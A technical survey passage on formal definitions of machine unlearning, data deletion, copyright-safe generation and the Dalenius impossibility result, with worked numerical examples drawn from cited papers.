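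The condition also rules out models that avoid the right answer. Suppose $M$ always ranks Anna's city last. An extractor that names the top-ranked city is never right, while a simulator that names a city without information about Anna's is right one time in twelve. This difference of 8.3 percentage points exceeds the tolerance. Refusing to answer would not help the simulator, because another test could check whether the output names a city.

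### What the fine print changes

The template fixes the simulator before $z$, so one simulator must work for every $z$. Suppose $z$ is the product of two large random primes, and $M$ has memorised the primes but $R$ has not. An extractor can read the primes from $M$. If we could choose the simulator after $z$, we could write the primes into it, and the leak would not count. A simulator fixed in advance would have to factor every such $z$, which no known efficient program can do.

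A stricter version requires a single simulator that works for every extractor, so an auditor would have only one program to check. The simulator may run the extractor but not look inside it. Lindell's definition of *black-box zero knowledge* has this form, and the simulator for the colouring proof satisfies it.

The definition also depends on how much computing time the simulator gets. With unlimited time, the simulator could factor the product itself, so a model that reveals the primes would satisfy the definition. If the simulator had much less time than the extractor, it might be unable to run the extractor, and even an exact copy of $R$ could fail the definition. A sensible limit is the extractor's computing time plus a stated overhead. If the extractor needs one hour and the simulator needs 1,000, the claim is only that people with $R$ could get the same result in 1,000 hours.

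The class of tests determines what counts as a leak. Suppose $M$ contains Anna's city encrypted with a strong randomised cipher, and nobody has kept the key. A simulator can encrypt junk instead. Efficient tests can't distinguish the two ciphertexts, but a test with unlimited computation may. If the only test is whether the output names the right city, other traces, such as signs in the weights that someone tried to remove facts about Anna, don't count as leaks.

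The definition has to specify what access the extractor has to $M$ and what access the simulator has to $R$. An extractor with white-box access can output all the weights of $M$, so the simulator has to produce weights that could pass for them. This is much easier if the simulator can read the weights of $R$ than if it can only query $R$. Simulation from queries alone is a far stronger requirement, which also appears in the theory of program obfuscation.

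### A published test for unlearned models

*Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues, 2025) defines unlearning as a game. An adversary knows the original model, its training data, the data to be forgotten, and the training and unlearning algorithms. It is given access to either the unlearned model or a *mirror model*, retrained without the forgotten data, and has to guess which one it has. A method achieves *computational unlearning* if no efficient adversary can guess more than negligibly better than chance. The definition has white-box and black-box versions.

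All four unlearning methods failed in tests on ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on a standard set of small photographs. One of the four has a formal guarantee that the resulting model is close to a retrained one. Such guarantees usually permit a fixed difference between the two models, as does the (ε,δ) definition in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), whereas the game permits only a negligible one.

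Brimhall and colleagues also proved that a deterministic method can pass only if it produces exactly the same model as retraining, because the adversary can run the method too and check whether the result matches the model it was given. If retraining gives unpredictably different models each time, no deterministic method can pass. Differential privacy can satisfy the black-box version, but only if the model is no more useful than an untrained one, because if each training example has a negligible effect, all of them together do too.

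This game measures how closely a model resembles a retrained one, so a model can fail it merely because the adversary recognises side effects of the unlearning method, even if no forgotten knowledge has leaked. The simulation template measures what an extractor gains from the model, and it becomes trivial when the adversary knows as much as it does in the game. If $z$ contains the original model and all the training data, the simulator can carry out the unlearning itself and run the extractor on the result. Every model then passes, because someone who already has the forgotten data learns nothing new from the model.

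### Deletion that leaves no trace

Cryptographers first applied the real-and-ideal method to deletion by companies and other organisations that store personal data. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, compare a real world, in which Anna sends a company data and later asks for its deletion, with an ideal world in which she never contacts the company. Everyone else, including possible attackers, makes up the *environment*. The definition requires

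$$(\text{company's memory},\ \text{environment's view})_{\text{real}}\approx(\text{company's memory},\ \text{environment's view})_{\text{ideal}}.$$

This must hold for every efficient requester and environment. The main version allows tests with unlimited computation, a weaker one allows only efficient tests, and a *perfect* version allows no difference.

Erasing Anna's file is often not enough. If the company stores files side by side, the gap left behind can reveal the file's size. The company also can't share her data while storing it, because the environment's view would then differ between the two worlds. Garg and colleagues relax this requirement for cases such as a small storage company that rents space from a larger one. The small company can meet the relaxed definition if the larger one also deletes data properly on request.

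A company cannot find some traces. Suppose it gives each user a pseudonym by scrambling their name with a secret key. Anna registers, receives the pseudonym X7Q and opens a second account under the name X7Q. If she deletes only the first account, the company still has X7Q and the key, so it can recover "Anna". But it could not have known where the second account's name came from. The definition excludes such cases by forbidding the requester to pass messages to the environment and by requiring deletion of everything the requester sent. Text collected to train language models probably contains many similar dependencies, because people quote and paraphrase each other.

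Garg and colleagues assume that the company is honest. In general, the company can't prove to Anna that it has deleted her data, because it could have kept a secret copy. Exceptions include cases where the company's storage is limited or the data is held in a quantum state. Similarly, even if a released model is certified to lack some knowledge, the developer may have kept the old weights.

### Simulating what the company keeps

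The requirement that others see no difference rules out even a public message board, since anyone can read Anna's posts before she deletes them. *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy* (Godin and Lamontagne, 2022) drops this requirement and gives a weaker definition. A simulator is given only the environment's exchanges with the company and has to produce a convincing copy of the company's memory after the deletion. The same simulator has to work for every environment. If it succeeds, everything the company still holds about Anna was already available to others.

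They prove that the weak definition and privacy together imply the strong one. If the error is at most $\varepsilon_1$ for the weak definition and $\varepsilon_2$ for privacy, it is at most $2(\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2)$ for the strong definition.

A company can satisfy the weak definition without deleting anything by sending its entire memory to everyone who contacts it, because the simulator can then copy what the environment received. Godin and Lamontagne accept this loophole because they are concerned with honest companies.

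The definition can also reject a company that deletes everything properly. Suppose the company picks a random number $x$ for each user, stores it, and sends the user $y=f(x)$, where $f$ is easy to compute but hard to reverse. On request, it deletes $x$. An efficient simulator gets only the remaining users' values $y$, so it can't reconstruct the numbers in the company's memory. Giving the simulator the company's random numbers would solve this, but Godin and Lamontagne decided against it, partly because it would weaken the definition further.

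They also suggest that a company could publish a simulator alongside its source code, and that an independent auditor could run experiments to check whether the two produce matching results.

### Deletion as control

*Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2023) calls the strong definition *deletion-as-confidentiality* and the weak one *simulatable deletion*. It proposes a third, *deletion-as-control*, under which a company may use Anna's data freely until she asks for its deletion. After that, the company's memory may depend on her data only to the extent that the data has already influenced other people. If Bob has copied Anna's post to a message board, the board may keep Bob's copy.

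The definition compares two runs of the company's program. In the real run, the program uses random numbers $\rho$, exchanges messages with Anna and others, and ends in some state after Anna's deletion. A simulator takes $\rho$, the other people's messages and the final state, and outputs new random numbers $\rho'$. The second run uses $\rho'$ and replays the other people's messages without Anna. The company satisfies the definition if $\rho'$ and $\rho$ are (ε,δ)-indistinguishable and both runs end in the same state with probability at least $1-\delta$, because a run without Anna can then account for the state left after her deletion.

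In a small example adapted from theirs, a company stores a single number from 0 to 11. It starts with a random value, adds every number that users send, modulo 12, and ignores deletion requests. Suppose it starts at 7, Anna sends 4 and the others send 3, which gives 14, or 2 modulo 12. The simulator proposes a starting value of 11, which also gives 2 when only the others' 3 is added. A start at 11 is as likely as one at 7, so the company satisfies the definition perfectly. The random starting value in effect encrypts Anna's number with a one-time pad.

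This works only if the company has not kept the starting value. The model used by Garg and colleagues lets a company reread its random numbers without counting them as part of its memory, so the company could encrypt its records with them, delete nothing, and still satisfy the definition. Cohen and colleagues prevent this by letting the program read each random number only once.

They compare the definitions on four systems. In the table, "works" means that some version of the system satisfies the definition and meaningfully deletes data. "Too strict" means that no version can satisfy the definition, and "too weak" means that a version can satisfy it without meaningfully deleting data.

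| System | Deletion-as-confidentiality | Machine unlearning | Simulatable deletion | Deletion-as-control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private cloud storage | Works | Does not apply | Works | Works |
| Public bulletin board | Too strict | Does not apply | Too weak | Works |
| Model trained once on users' data and published | Works | Works | Too weak | Works |
| Public phone directory with usage statistics | Too strict | Does not apply | Too weak | Works |

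The bulletin board shows why simulatable deletion can be too weak. If the board records which posts people have read, the definition allows it to keep Anna's posts after she asks for their deletion, because other people have already seen them. Godin and Lamontagne's own message board keeps no such records, so it must delete her posts.

Deletion-as-control and the retraining standard can require very different things of the published model. A company can satisfy deletion-as-control by training with differential privacy, deleting the dataset afterwards and ignoring every later deletion request, because no individual had much influence on the model. But if everyone who contributed data asks for deletion, the retraining standard requires a model about as useless as an untrained one, while deletion-as-control lets the company keep the accurate one.

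The guarantee weakens in proportion to the size of the group that asks for deletion. A fact in thousands of people's data can therefore stay in the model even if they all delete their data. Deletion-as-control limits one person's influence and is not a definition of absent knowledge. Cohen and colleagues add that differential privacy should not protect a company that has to give up the benefits of data it collected without proper consent.

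### When retraining exposes other people

Even perfect retraining can harm people who never asked for deletion. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the median. Suppose a company has salary records of 20,000, 30,000, 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000, and publishes the median, 40,000. Anna, who earns 50,000, then has her record deleted. If the company takes the lower of the two middle values when the number of records is even, the new median is 30,000, which is somebody else's exact salary.

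An exact median reveals a salary even without deletions, so the leak could be blamed on the statistic rather than the deletions. The paper's main theorem addresses this by using a task that an algorithm can perform once while satisfying a weaker form of differential privacy than usual. The database contains people's records and some blank entries, and the number of blanks determines which batch of statistics about the people the algorithm has to release. One batch, with some noise added, reveals little about anyone. But an attacker who controls the blanks can delete them one by one and collect every batch, which is enough to reconstruct almost the entire database. The number of blanks required can grow arbitrarily slowly with the size of the database.

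This attack works against any algorithm, including retraining, that stays accurate after every deletion. The task is artificial, but the researchers also exposed individual records in simulations with *k-means*, a common method for sorting data into clusters.

The simulation template would not detect a leak that comes from the difference between the models before and after deletion. If $z$ contains the earlier model, a simulator can compare that model with the reference model and learn as much as an extractor that compares it with the unlearned model $M$. The leak remains even if $M$ is identical to a retrained model.

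Cohen, Kohen and colleagues therefore propose a definition that protects the remaining records. Let $A(D)$ be the first output computed from a dataset $D$, and $A(D,y_1,\dots,y_i)$ the output after the deletion of records $y_1$ to $y_i$. An algorithm is *k-undeleted-safe* if one simulator can reproduce the whole sequence of outputs from the first output and the deleted records, for every dataset and up to $k$ deletions:

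$$\mathrm{Sim}\bigl(A(D),y_1,\dots,y_k\bigr)\approx\bigl(A(D),\,A(D,y_1),\,\dots,\,A(D,y_1,\dots,y_k)\bigr).$$

Stronger versions let the attacker choose deletions in response to earlier outputs and use side information about the dataset.

An exact total passes because the five salaries add up to 200,000, and a simulator given Anna's salary of 50,000 can work out that the next total will be 150,000. The exact median fails because the simulator can't work out that it will drop to 30,000. A company can add noise to the first total for differential privacy and then subtract each deleted salary exactly. This protects the people who remain, and the error doesn't grow with the number of deletions. If the company also wants to protect the deleted people through every update, the error must grow at least logarithmically with the number of deletions.

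The definition does not limit what the first output reveals, and it does not require the company to delete anything. A company that publishes the median once and ignores all deletion requests satisfies it. A developer who wants to certify that Anna's data is gone without exposing anyone else's would therefore need both this definition and a definition of deletion.

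## Choosing the reference model and the measure of closeness

A developer who claims that a model reveals nothing beyond a reference model must choose the reference model and how to measure the model's distance from it. A definition made for copyright shows how much both choices matter.

To prove infringement in the United States, a copyright holder has to show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar to it. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, built a definition on these two conditions. For each protected work $C$, the developer names a *safe* model, $\mathrm{safe}_C$, trained without access to $C$. A model $p$ is *k-near access-free* if, for every such work, every prompt $x$ and every output $y$,

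$$p(y\mid x)\;\le\;2^{k}\,\mathrm{safe}_C(y\mid x).$$

Summing over outputs gives the same limit for any event, such as "the output closely resembles $C$". Suppose the safe model would produce a close copy of some passage with probability $2^{-40}$, about one in a trillion. With $k=10$, the model's own probability is at most $2^{10}\cdot 2^{-40}=2^{-30}$, about one in a billion.

A budget of ten bits would be far too large for a short fact. If the safe model names an invented person's birth city one time in twelve, 3.58 bits are enough to let the other model name it every time. Vyas and colleagues point out that a leak of a few bits can seriously violate someone's privacy, while copyright does not protect such short pieces of text.

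Vyas and colleagues also allow a weaker measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio $p/\mathrm{safe}_C$ over the model's outputs instead of limiting it for each output. If a model recites the passage in 1 percent of its answers and otherwise behaves like the safe model, the average is only about 0.32 bits, but the logarithm for the passage is 33 bits. The averaged measure therefore limits copying only if the logarithm is rarely far from its average, which they add as a condition.

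Both measures compare only outputs. A model whose weights encode the whole training set can still be near access-free, so the definition gives no guarantee against an extractor that reads or retrains the weights. Lee and colleagues' imitator shows the same weakness. Its outputs matched those of a model that had never seen Korean, yet it quickly relearned the language.

### Building a model from two shards

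Training a separate safe model for every protected work would be very expensive. Vyas and colleagues instead split the training data into two shards, so that each work is in only one of them, and train a model on each. For any work, one of the two models, $q_1$ or $q_2$, has never seen it and can serve as the safe model. The released model gives each output the smaller of its two probabilities, rescaled so that they add up to 1:

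$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\min\{q_1(y\mid x),\,q_2(y\mid x)\}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \min\{q_1(y\mid x),\,q_2(y\mid x)\}.$$

Since $p$ is never more than $1/Z(x)$ times either model's probability, the budget for prompt $x$ is $k_x=\log_2(1/Z(x))$. The sum $Z(x)$ measures how much the two models overlap.

In their example, $q_1$ recites one protected work half the time and $q_2$ recites another half the time. Otherwise, both draw from the same distribution of harmless outputs. Each work has probability zero under one of the models, so taking the minimum removes both. The remaining probabilities, all for harmless outputs, add up to $Z=1/2$. The released model never recites either work and is within 1 bit of both $q_1$ and $q_2$.

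Finding the minimum over all possible texts is impractical, so they also give a sampling method. It draws an output from a model trained on all the data and rejects the output if its probability under that model is more than $2^k$ times its probability under at least one of the shard models. If the method accepts a share $\nu$ of the outputs, the guarantee is $k+\log_2(1/\nu)$ bits. Rejecting half of them weakens the guarantee by one bit.

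The guarantee fails if a work appears in both shards, perhaps because a review quotes it at length. Both models may then reproduce the work, and taking their minimum won't remove it. If each work appears in at most $m$ items, splitting the data into $m+1$ shards solves this, but it requires finding every item that contains the work. Licensing doesn't solve the problem either, because a licensed parody may contain protected passages from the original.

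*Anchored Decoding* (2026) applies near access-freeness to a pair of language models, a safe one trained only on permissively licensed text and a stronger, risky one. It moves the safe model's predictions towards the risky model's while trying to keep the divergence from the safe model within a budget. *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (2026) found that when the budget is set per token, the total grows with the length of the output, and that the setting used in *Anchored Decoding* certified nothing for any protected passage tested. If a passage has 200 tokens and each has a surprisal of 3 bits under the safe model, a total budget of 600 bits permits verbatim recital, and a budget of 3 bits per token reaches that total at the end of the passage. In the tests, the method leaked text only where the budget gave no guarantee.

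The budget does not have to grow with the length of the answer. A developer can draw 16 answers from the safe model and release the best one. This makes no answer more than 16 times as probable as it is under the safe model, which is a budget of 4 bits for an answer of any length. The drawback is that the risky model contributes nothing to the answers.

### Verbatim copying within the rules

Cohen (2026) proved in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that near access-free models can still let people copy training data word for word. One proof uses the two-shard construction. Suppose the training algorithm adds a lookup table to each model, so that a short description of a work in its shard makes the model recite that work. Someone who has never read a children's book enters a description of its themes. The model with the book in its shard gives the book's text probability 1 and everything else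 0. The other model gives the text a tiny probability, say $2^{-1000}$. The minimum of the two probabilities is above zero only for the book's text, so after rescaling, the released model recites it every time.

The theorem about shards still holds, but for this prompt $Z(x)=2^{-1000}$, so the budget is 1,000 bits, and a certificate of 1,000 bits excludes nothing. The construction guarantees only a budget that depends on the prompt, and that budget can be very large for the prompts that matter.

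Cohen's other proof shows that a small, fixed budget for each answer doesn't protect the training data if people can ask more than once. In the proof, the safe model answers every prompt with a fair coin toss, which reveals nothing. The released model answers prompt number $j$ with the $j$th bit of the training data. The safe model gives that bit probability 1/2, so the released model is within 1 bit of the safe model on every prompt. A user who asks for every bit in turn reconstructs the whole dataset.

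Lowering the budget only slows this down. With $k=0.1$, the model can give the correct bit 53.6 percent of the time. A user who asks 10,000 times and takes the majority answer then has less than a one in a hundred billion chance of getting that bit wrong.

If each answer has a budget of $k$ bits, $m$ answers together have a limit of $mk$ bits. At $k=10$, four answers can use up the 40 bits that protected the passage in the first example. A certificate for single prompts therefore needs either a limit on the number of prompts or a definition that covers the whole conversation.

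An earlier attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi, which Cohen discusses, suggests that the problem occurs in practice. They queried an image generator repeatedly and kept the output closest to a protected image. When the prompt was the image's original caption, the chance of infringement rose from 0.40 percent for one query to 13.64 percent for many. With optimised prompts, it rose from 8.52 to 77.36 percent. Their version of the sampling method fixed the share of accepted outputs instead of the threshold $k$, so the original guarantee does not directly apply to it.

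The choice of reference also has a legal weakness. Cohen agrees with critics that a defendant who copied a work cannot escape liability by showing that a model without access to it would probably have produced the same thing.

### The clean room

Companies that want to build a compatible product without copying sometimes use a *clean room*, where engineers receive a description of what the original does but never see it. Cohen's definition applies this idea to everything a user does with a model. In the real world, the user has some auxiliary information, interacts with the model as often as they like, and produces a work. In the clean room, the user does the same with a model trained on the same data without one protected work and everything derived from it.

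A user is *β-blameless* if they copy the missing work in the clean room with probability at most $\beta$, whichever work is missing and whatever the user knows. The same limit covers protected works that the training data never drew on. Training is *(κ,β)-clean* if every β-blameless user copies any protected work in the real world with probability at most $\kappa$. Someone who types in a whole book and asks the model to repeat it would also copy it in the clean room, so the definition does not protect them. Someone who enters only the book's themes is blameless, and a lookup table that outputs the book in response violates the definition.

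Differential privacy can provide this protection if the dataset is *golden*, meaning that at most one item derives from any protected work. For (ε,δ)-differentially private training on data that gives access to $N$ protected works, Cohen proves that a β-blameless user copies with probability at most

$$\kappa=(e^{\varepsilon}N+1)\,\beta+N\delta.$$

The factor $N$ means that $\beta$ must be very small. With $\varepsilon=5$, $N=200{,}000$ and $\delta=0$, someone writing a wedding toast who accepts a 10 percent risk of copying needs a $\beta$ of about $3\times10^{-9}$. A novelist who accepts a risk of one in a billion needs about $3\times10^{-17}$. The paper gives less strict figures of $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-15}$, which do not follow from its formula. Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user can achieve a $\beta$ between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-9}$, but only the lower end of that range would be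 enough for the toast.

Cohen thinks building a golden dataset large enough to pretrain a general-purpose model is hopeless, but building one with tens of thousands of items is feasible, for instance for fine-tuning. Nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless. The definition still fixes the weaknesses that the proofs relied on, because it covers both the use of many prompts and prompts that depend on the protected work.

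### Altered inputs

Measuring distance on the forgotten examples alone can miss knowledge that shows on slightly different ones. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, tested image classifiers that had unlearned half the images of one class. They added small disturbances to the forgotten images and compared how often the unlearned model $m$ and a retrained model $a$ still gave the correct label $y$. For altered images $x'$ drawn from within a distance $\tau$ of the original, they define *residual knowledge* as

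$$r_\tau=\frac{\Pr[m(x')=y]}{\Pr[a(x')=y]}.$$

If the unlearned model recognises 90 of 100 altered versions and the retrained model 60, the ratio is 1.5. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, more than 7 percent of the forgotten images showed residual knowledge at a distance of about 0.03.

Some methods that did well on other measures did badly on this one. On a smaller dataset, a method based on a linear approximation of the network stayed within 3.2 percentage points of retraining, averaged over four kinds of accuracy, but its ratio remained above 1. Fine-tuning only on the retained images left the ratio about as high as before unlearning. Hsu and colleagues' remedy, which trains the model to fail on altered versions of the forgotten images, kept the ratio near 1 for small alterations and lowered it below 1 for larger ones. They regard a ratio below 1 as more tolerable,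 but an extractor can also exploit unusually poor recognition, as with the suspiciously improbable birth cities in Kaleem's models.

Hsu and colleagues argue that such differences can appear even when a method has an (ε,δ) certificate. This is consistent with the certificate, which compares the *distributions* of models that unlearning and retraining produce. The certificate's bound also applies to anything computed from a model, including its answer to an altered image. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, if 10 percent of retrained models recognise a particular altered image, at most 11.1 percent of unlearned models can. The ratio $r_\tau$ instead compares one unlearned model with one retrained model. Two models retrained from different random starting points would usually also disagree on some altered images, so part of the 7 percent may come from chance differences in training.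 Comparing two retrained models would show how large that part is.

The paper also proves that searching for altered images can reveal a larger difference between the models than $\varepsilon$ suggests. The likelihood ratio may exceed $e^{2\varepsilon}$ with probability

$$\frac{2\delta}{1-e^{-\varepsilon}},$$

which is about 0.02 percent for the values above and zero when $\delta=0$. Hsu and colleagues present this as the probability that it happens, but it can only be an upper limit. Exact retraining satisfies every (ε,δ) condition, and its likelihood ratio is always 1.

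A second theorem, described as showing that disagreement is inevitable, uses the geometry of high-dimensional spheres. If a region covers half of such a sphere, almost every point lies close to it. On a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, at least 95 percent of points lie within 0.03 of the region. But the theorem has to assume that the unlearned and retrained models already disagree on at least half of all possible inputs. Even then, the probability of disagreement it gives is no more than 0.02 percent in this example.

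Of the eight existing methods tested on the full CIFAR-10 dataset, only one, which adds noise during training, comes with a formal guarantee, so the experiments are better evidence about the tested methods than about certificates. The experiments still give auditors a reason to include altered inputs when they measure distance, since a model can match the reference on every forgotten example and still differ from it on slightly altered versions of those examples.

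### A game that cancels the attacker's bias

Many evaluations of unlearning use a *membership inference attack*, which guesses whether a model was trained on a given item. The raw score can mislead. If the forgotten items happen to be unusual, an attack may do better against a retrained model than against a badly unlearned one. *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2024) proposes a cryptographic game to correct for this.

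The game randomly divides a dataset into a retain set, a forget set and a test set, with the forget and test sets equal in size. The developer trains a model on the retain and forget sets, then unlearns the forget set. An adversary receives the unlearned model and a source of items, all from either the forget set or the test set, and must guess which set they come from. Its *advantage* is the difference between how often it guesses "forget set" in the two cases, averaged over all possible divisions of the data. *Unlearning quality* is 1 minus the largest advantage of any efficient adversary.

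Retraining always scores exactly 1. Retraining uses neither the forget set nor the test set, so swapping them does not change the resulting model, and any preference the adversary has for particular items cancels out.

Averaging over all divisions is impossible in practice, so the *SWAP test* averages over one division and the same division with the forget and test sets exchanged. Suppose an adversary guesses "forget set" for every cat, and cats make up 60 percent of the forget set and 40 percent of the test set. Its advantage against a retrained model is 0.2. After the exchange it is −0.2, so the average is zero. If a leak adds 0.1 in both cases, the advantages become 0.3 and −0.1, and their average is the 0.1 due to the leak.

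Two unrelated random divisions would not work. Tu and colleagues prove that when the divisions overlap, an adversary with a hard-coded list of telltale items can usually win every time, even against retraining. A swapped pair avoids this because every item on the list changes sides.

They also prove that an (ε,δ) certificate limits the advantage to

$$2\left(1-\frac{2-2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}\right).$$

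For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a tiny $\delta$, the limit is about 0.10. Above $\varepsilon\approx1.1$ it exceeds 1 and so rules nothing out. Their experiments with differentially private training used $\varepsilon$ values of 50, 150 and 600. Quality fell as $\varepsilon$ rose, as they expected, but at these values no result could have violated the limit.

The table gives unlearning quality for ordinary training, with a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images to forget.

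| Method | Unlearning quality |
|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.587 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.574 |
| Retraining the last layer | 0.576 |
| Negative gradient steps | 0.628 |
| Saliency unlearning | 0.689 |
| Fisher forgetting | 0.709 |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 0.888 |
| Retraining from scratch | 0.993 |

A model that has unlearned nothing scores 0.587, which Tu and colleagues partly attribute to weak attacks. The definition requires the best efficient adversary, but their attacks test one item at a time and miss patterns across items. A stronger attack could lower every score except that of retraining, so 0.888 is an optimistic estimate.

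Selective synaptic dampening, the leading method, looks worse when measured by its error rate on the forgotten images. In Hsu and colleagues' tests, it left the model wrong on 66 percent of them, compared with 9 percent for a retrained model. The two studies removed different kinds of forget set, so their results are compatible, but an error rate that high would immediately distinguish the model from its reference.

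The game also requires forgotten and unused items to be interchangeable. A developer can arrange this for randomly chosen photographs, but when the aim is to remove a whole subject, such as the chemistry of explosives, there may be no comparable texts that the model never saw. Even a perfect score would mean only that nobody can tell which texts the model was trained on. The model might still have learned the same chemistry from other texts.

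### When the reference can already do the task

Yoon and colleagues want anyone who claims unlearning to name the reference model and say where it came from. Ideally, this is a model retrained under the same settings without the forget set. If that is too expensive, the developer could use the last version saved before the forget set entered training, or a smaller retrained model, and state what the substitute does and does not approximate. The developer should then compare outputs, general usefulness and recovery after fine-tuning with this reference.

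Their main argument is that a score without a reference has no clear meaning. A model that refuses every question gets the lowest possible score on a forget set, but a model retrained without that set may still answer some of the questions correctly using what it learned from other sources. Refusal can also hide what the data contributed. Suppose a company trained a model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning written by a competitor's model, and must now remove what its model learned from that data. The company could block the questions in the dataset but keep the general skill that its model acquired from them. Comparison with a model that never had the data would reveal the remaining skill.

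For dangerous knowledge, the same comparison can be worthless. Let $s(M)$ be the highest success rate that any extractor in the class achieves on a dangerous task with model $M$, and $s(R)$ the rate with the reference. A relative guarantee has the form

$$s(M)\le s(R)+\varepsilon .$$

If $s(R)$ is 60 percent, a model identical to the reference satisfies the condition with $\varepsilon=0$ and still succeeds 60 percent of the time. The argument for near access-freeness works because a safe model is extremely unlikely to reproduce a long text by accident. It doesn't carry over to chemistry, because a model can piece that together from permitted sources. Yoon and colleagues regard requiring a model to stay silent even about what it can work out from permitted sources as a policy matter that needs another name. They classify WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous questions, as a measure of capability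 suppression because it has no retrained reference.

Using several references does not remove the problem. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) combines $n$ models, at least $s$ of which are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities the models assign to it, divided by the average of all $n$. After $R$ failed attempts, it gives no answer. The probability of an unsafe answer is at most $R$ times the average for the $s$ safest models. For example, suppose two of three models are safe, $R=10$, and each safe model gives a dangerous answer one time in a million. The combination then gives that answer at most one time in 100,000, even if the third model always gives it. But if all three models readily give the answer, the combination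 will too. The bound also applies to each prompt separately, so leaks can add up across prompts. The algorithm may also often decline to answer, because even harmless language models can put little probability on the same answers.

The alternative is an absolute threshold, $s(M)\le\theta$. It suits dangerous knowledge because the harm does not depend on which documents the model learned from. A relative guarantee ensures that the model meets this threshold only if $s(R)\le\theta-\varepsilon$, so a developer who relies on closeness must still show that no extractor in the class does well on the reference. Failed extraction attempts cannot show this for the reference, just as they cannot for the original model.

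An absolute threshold also has problems. Someone has to choose the task and the value of $\theta$, and a skilled chemist may exceed $\theta$ without any model. The second problem disappears if the threshold instead limits how much the model raises people's success rate above what they achieve without one, which in effect makes having no model the reference. For example, suppose novices solve 20 percent of a set of weapons-related planning problems alone, 55 percent with the retrained model and 56 percent with the unlearned one. The unlearned model adds 1 percentage point compared with the retrained model and 36 compared with no model. The first figure is relevant to a person or company that wants its data removed, but a safety team needs the second.

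## Auxiliary information and the Dalenius impossibility result

In 1977, the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database, such as a census, should teach nobody anything about a person that they could not have learned without it. A developer who wants a model to give people no advantage over having no model has a similar goal. Dwork and Naor (2010) proved in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that useful databases cannot meet Dalenius's goal in general, because people may have auxiliary information from elsewhere.

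Dalenius's goal resembles semantic security, under which an encrypted message helps nobody work out anything about the original beyond its length. Dwork (2006), in *Differential Privacy*, notes that Dalenius stated his goal five years before cryptographers defined semantic security. Good ciphers are semantically secure, so a similar result for databases seemed possible. Dwork and Smith (2009), in *Differential Privacy for Statistics*, recall that the work that led to differential privacy began as an attempt to prove such a result. The researchers, who did not know Dalenius's paper, found that they could not prove it if the attacker might have arbitrary auxiliary information.

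Dwork and Naor explain the problem with an example. Suppose a database publishes the average heights of women of different nationalities, and someone knows that the radio presenter Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That fact alone reveals little about her height. But if the database gives the Lithuanian average as 66 inches, she must be 64 inches tall. The attack works even if her own height is not in the database, because it uses only other women's data.

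### The theorem

The general result needs a definition of usefulness, since a database that publishes nothing, or only random numbers, protects everyone. Dwork and Naor assume that there is a list of yes-or-no questions about the data whose answers people can mostly learn from the release but could not have predicted. Let $w$ be the list of answers. They measure its unpredictability by its *min-entropy*, which depends on the most likely list:

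$$H_\infty(w)=-\log_2\max_v\Pr[w=v].$$

A *privacy breach* is any string that a chosen checking program accepts when given the database, such as a person's exact height or diagnosis. Two conditions exclude trivial cases. First, the database must contain a breach of $\ell$ bits with probability at least $1-\gamma$, so that there is something to protect. Second, nobody who has only the release can produce a breach with probability above $\mu$, so the release gives some protection.

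The adversary knows the probability distribution from which the database was drawn, sees the release, and receives a clue $z$ from someone who has read the whole database. A simulator knows the same distribution and receives the same clue but never sees the release. The theorem states that for some way of writing clues there is an adversary such that, for every simulator,

$$\Pr[\text{adversary finds a breach}]-\Pr[\text{simulator finds a breach}]\;\ge\;\Delta,$$

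where $\Delta$ can be close to 1.

The proof turns the useful answers into the key of a one-time pad. Suppose first that the release reveals $w$ exactly. The writer of the clue finds a breach $y$ in the database and picks a random seed $s$. A *randomness extractor*, a function that condenses a long, partly predictable string into a shorter one that looks random, turns $w$ and $s$ into a key $r$ of $\ell$ bits. The clue is

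$$z=(s,\;y\oplus r),$$

where $\oplus$ flips each bit of $y$ at which $r$ has a 1. The adversary reads $w$ from the release, recomputes $r$ and decrypts $y$. The simulator does not have $w$, so the second half of the clue looks like random bits to it.

The key has to be unpredictable even to someone who knows $y$, since $w$ and $y$ come from the same database and may be related. Dwork and Naor therefore require $w$ to have a min-entropy of at least $3\ell+\Upsilon$, where $\Upsilon$ covers what the extractor loses. They show that knowing $y$ then almost always leaves at least $\ell+\Upsilon$ bits. If the extractor's output is within $\epsilon$ of perfectly random, the theorem holds with

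$$\Delta=1-(\gamma+\mu+\epsilon+2^{-\ell}).$$

For a 20-bit secret and $\epsilon=2^{-20}$, a standard extractor needs $\Upsilon=40$, so 100 unpredictable bits are enough. If $\gamma$ and $\mu$ are both 1 percent, the adversary's chance of success is about 98 percentage points higher than any simulator's.

Adding noise to the answers does not solve the problem as long as most answers stay correct. The clue writer can run the release procedure to get a noisy list like the adversary's, derive the key from it, and add a correction string that lets the adversary recover the same key from a slightly different list. The correction string cannot reveal much by itself, because the writer computes it from a release assumed to be safe.

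The attack needs little computation if the clue writer can find a breach efficiently. Dwork and Naor concede that the adversary is arguably contrived, since someone has to construct a clue to fit the release. They conclude that any promise of privacy has to address auxiliary information, and that the usefulness of the release is the obstacle to privacy.

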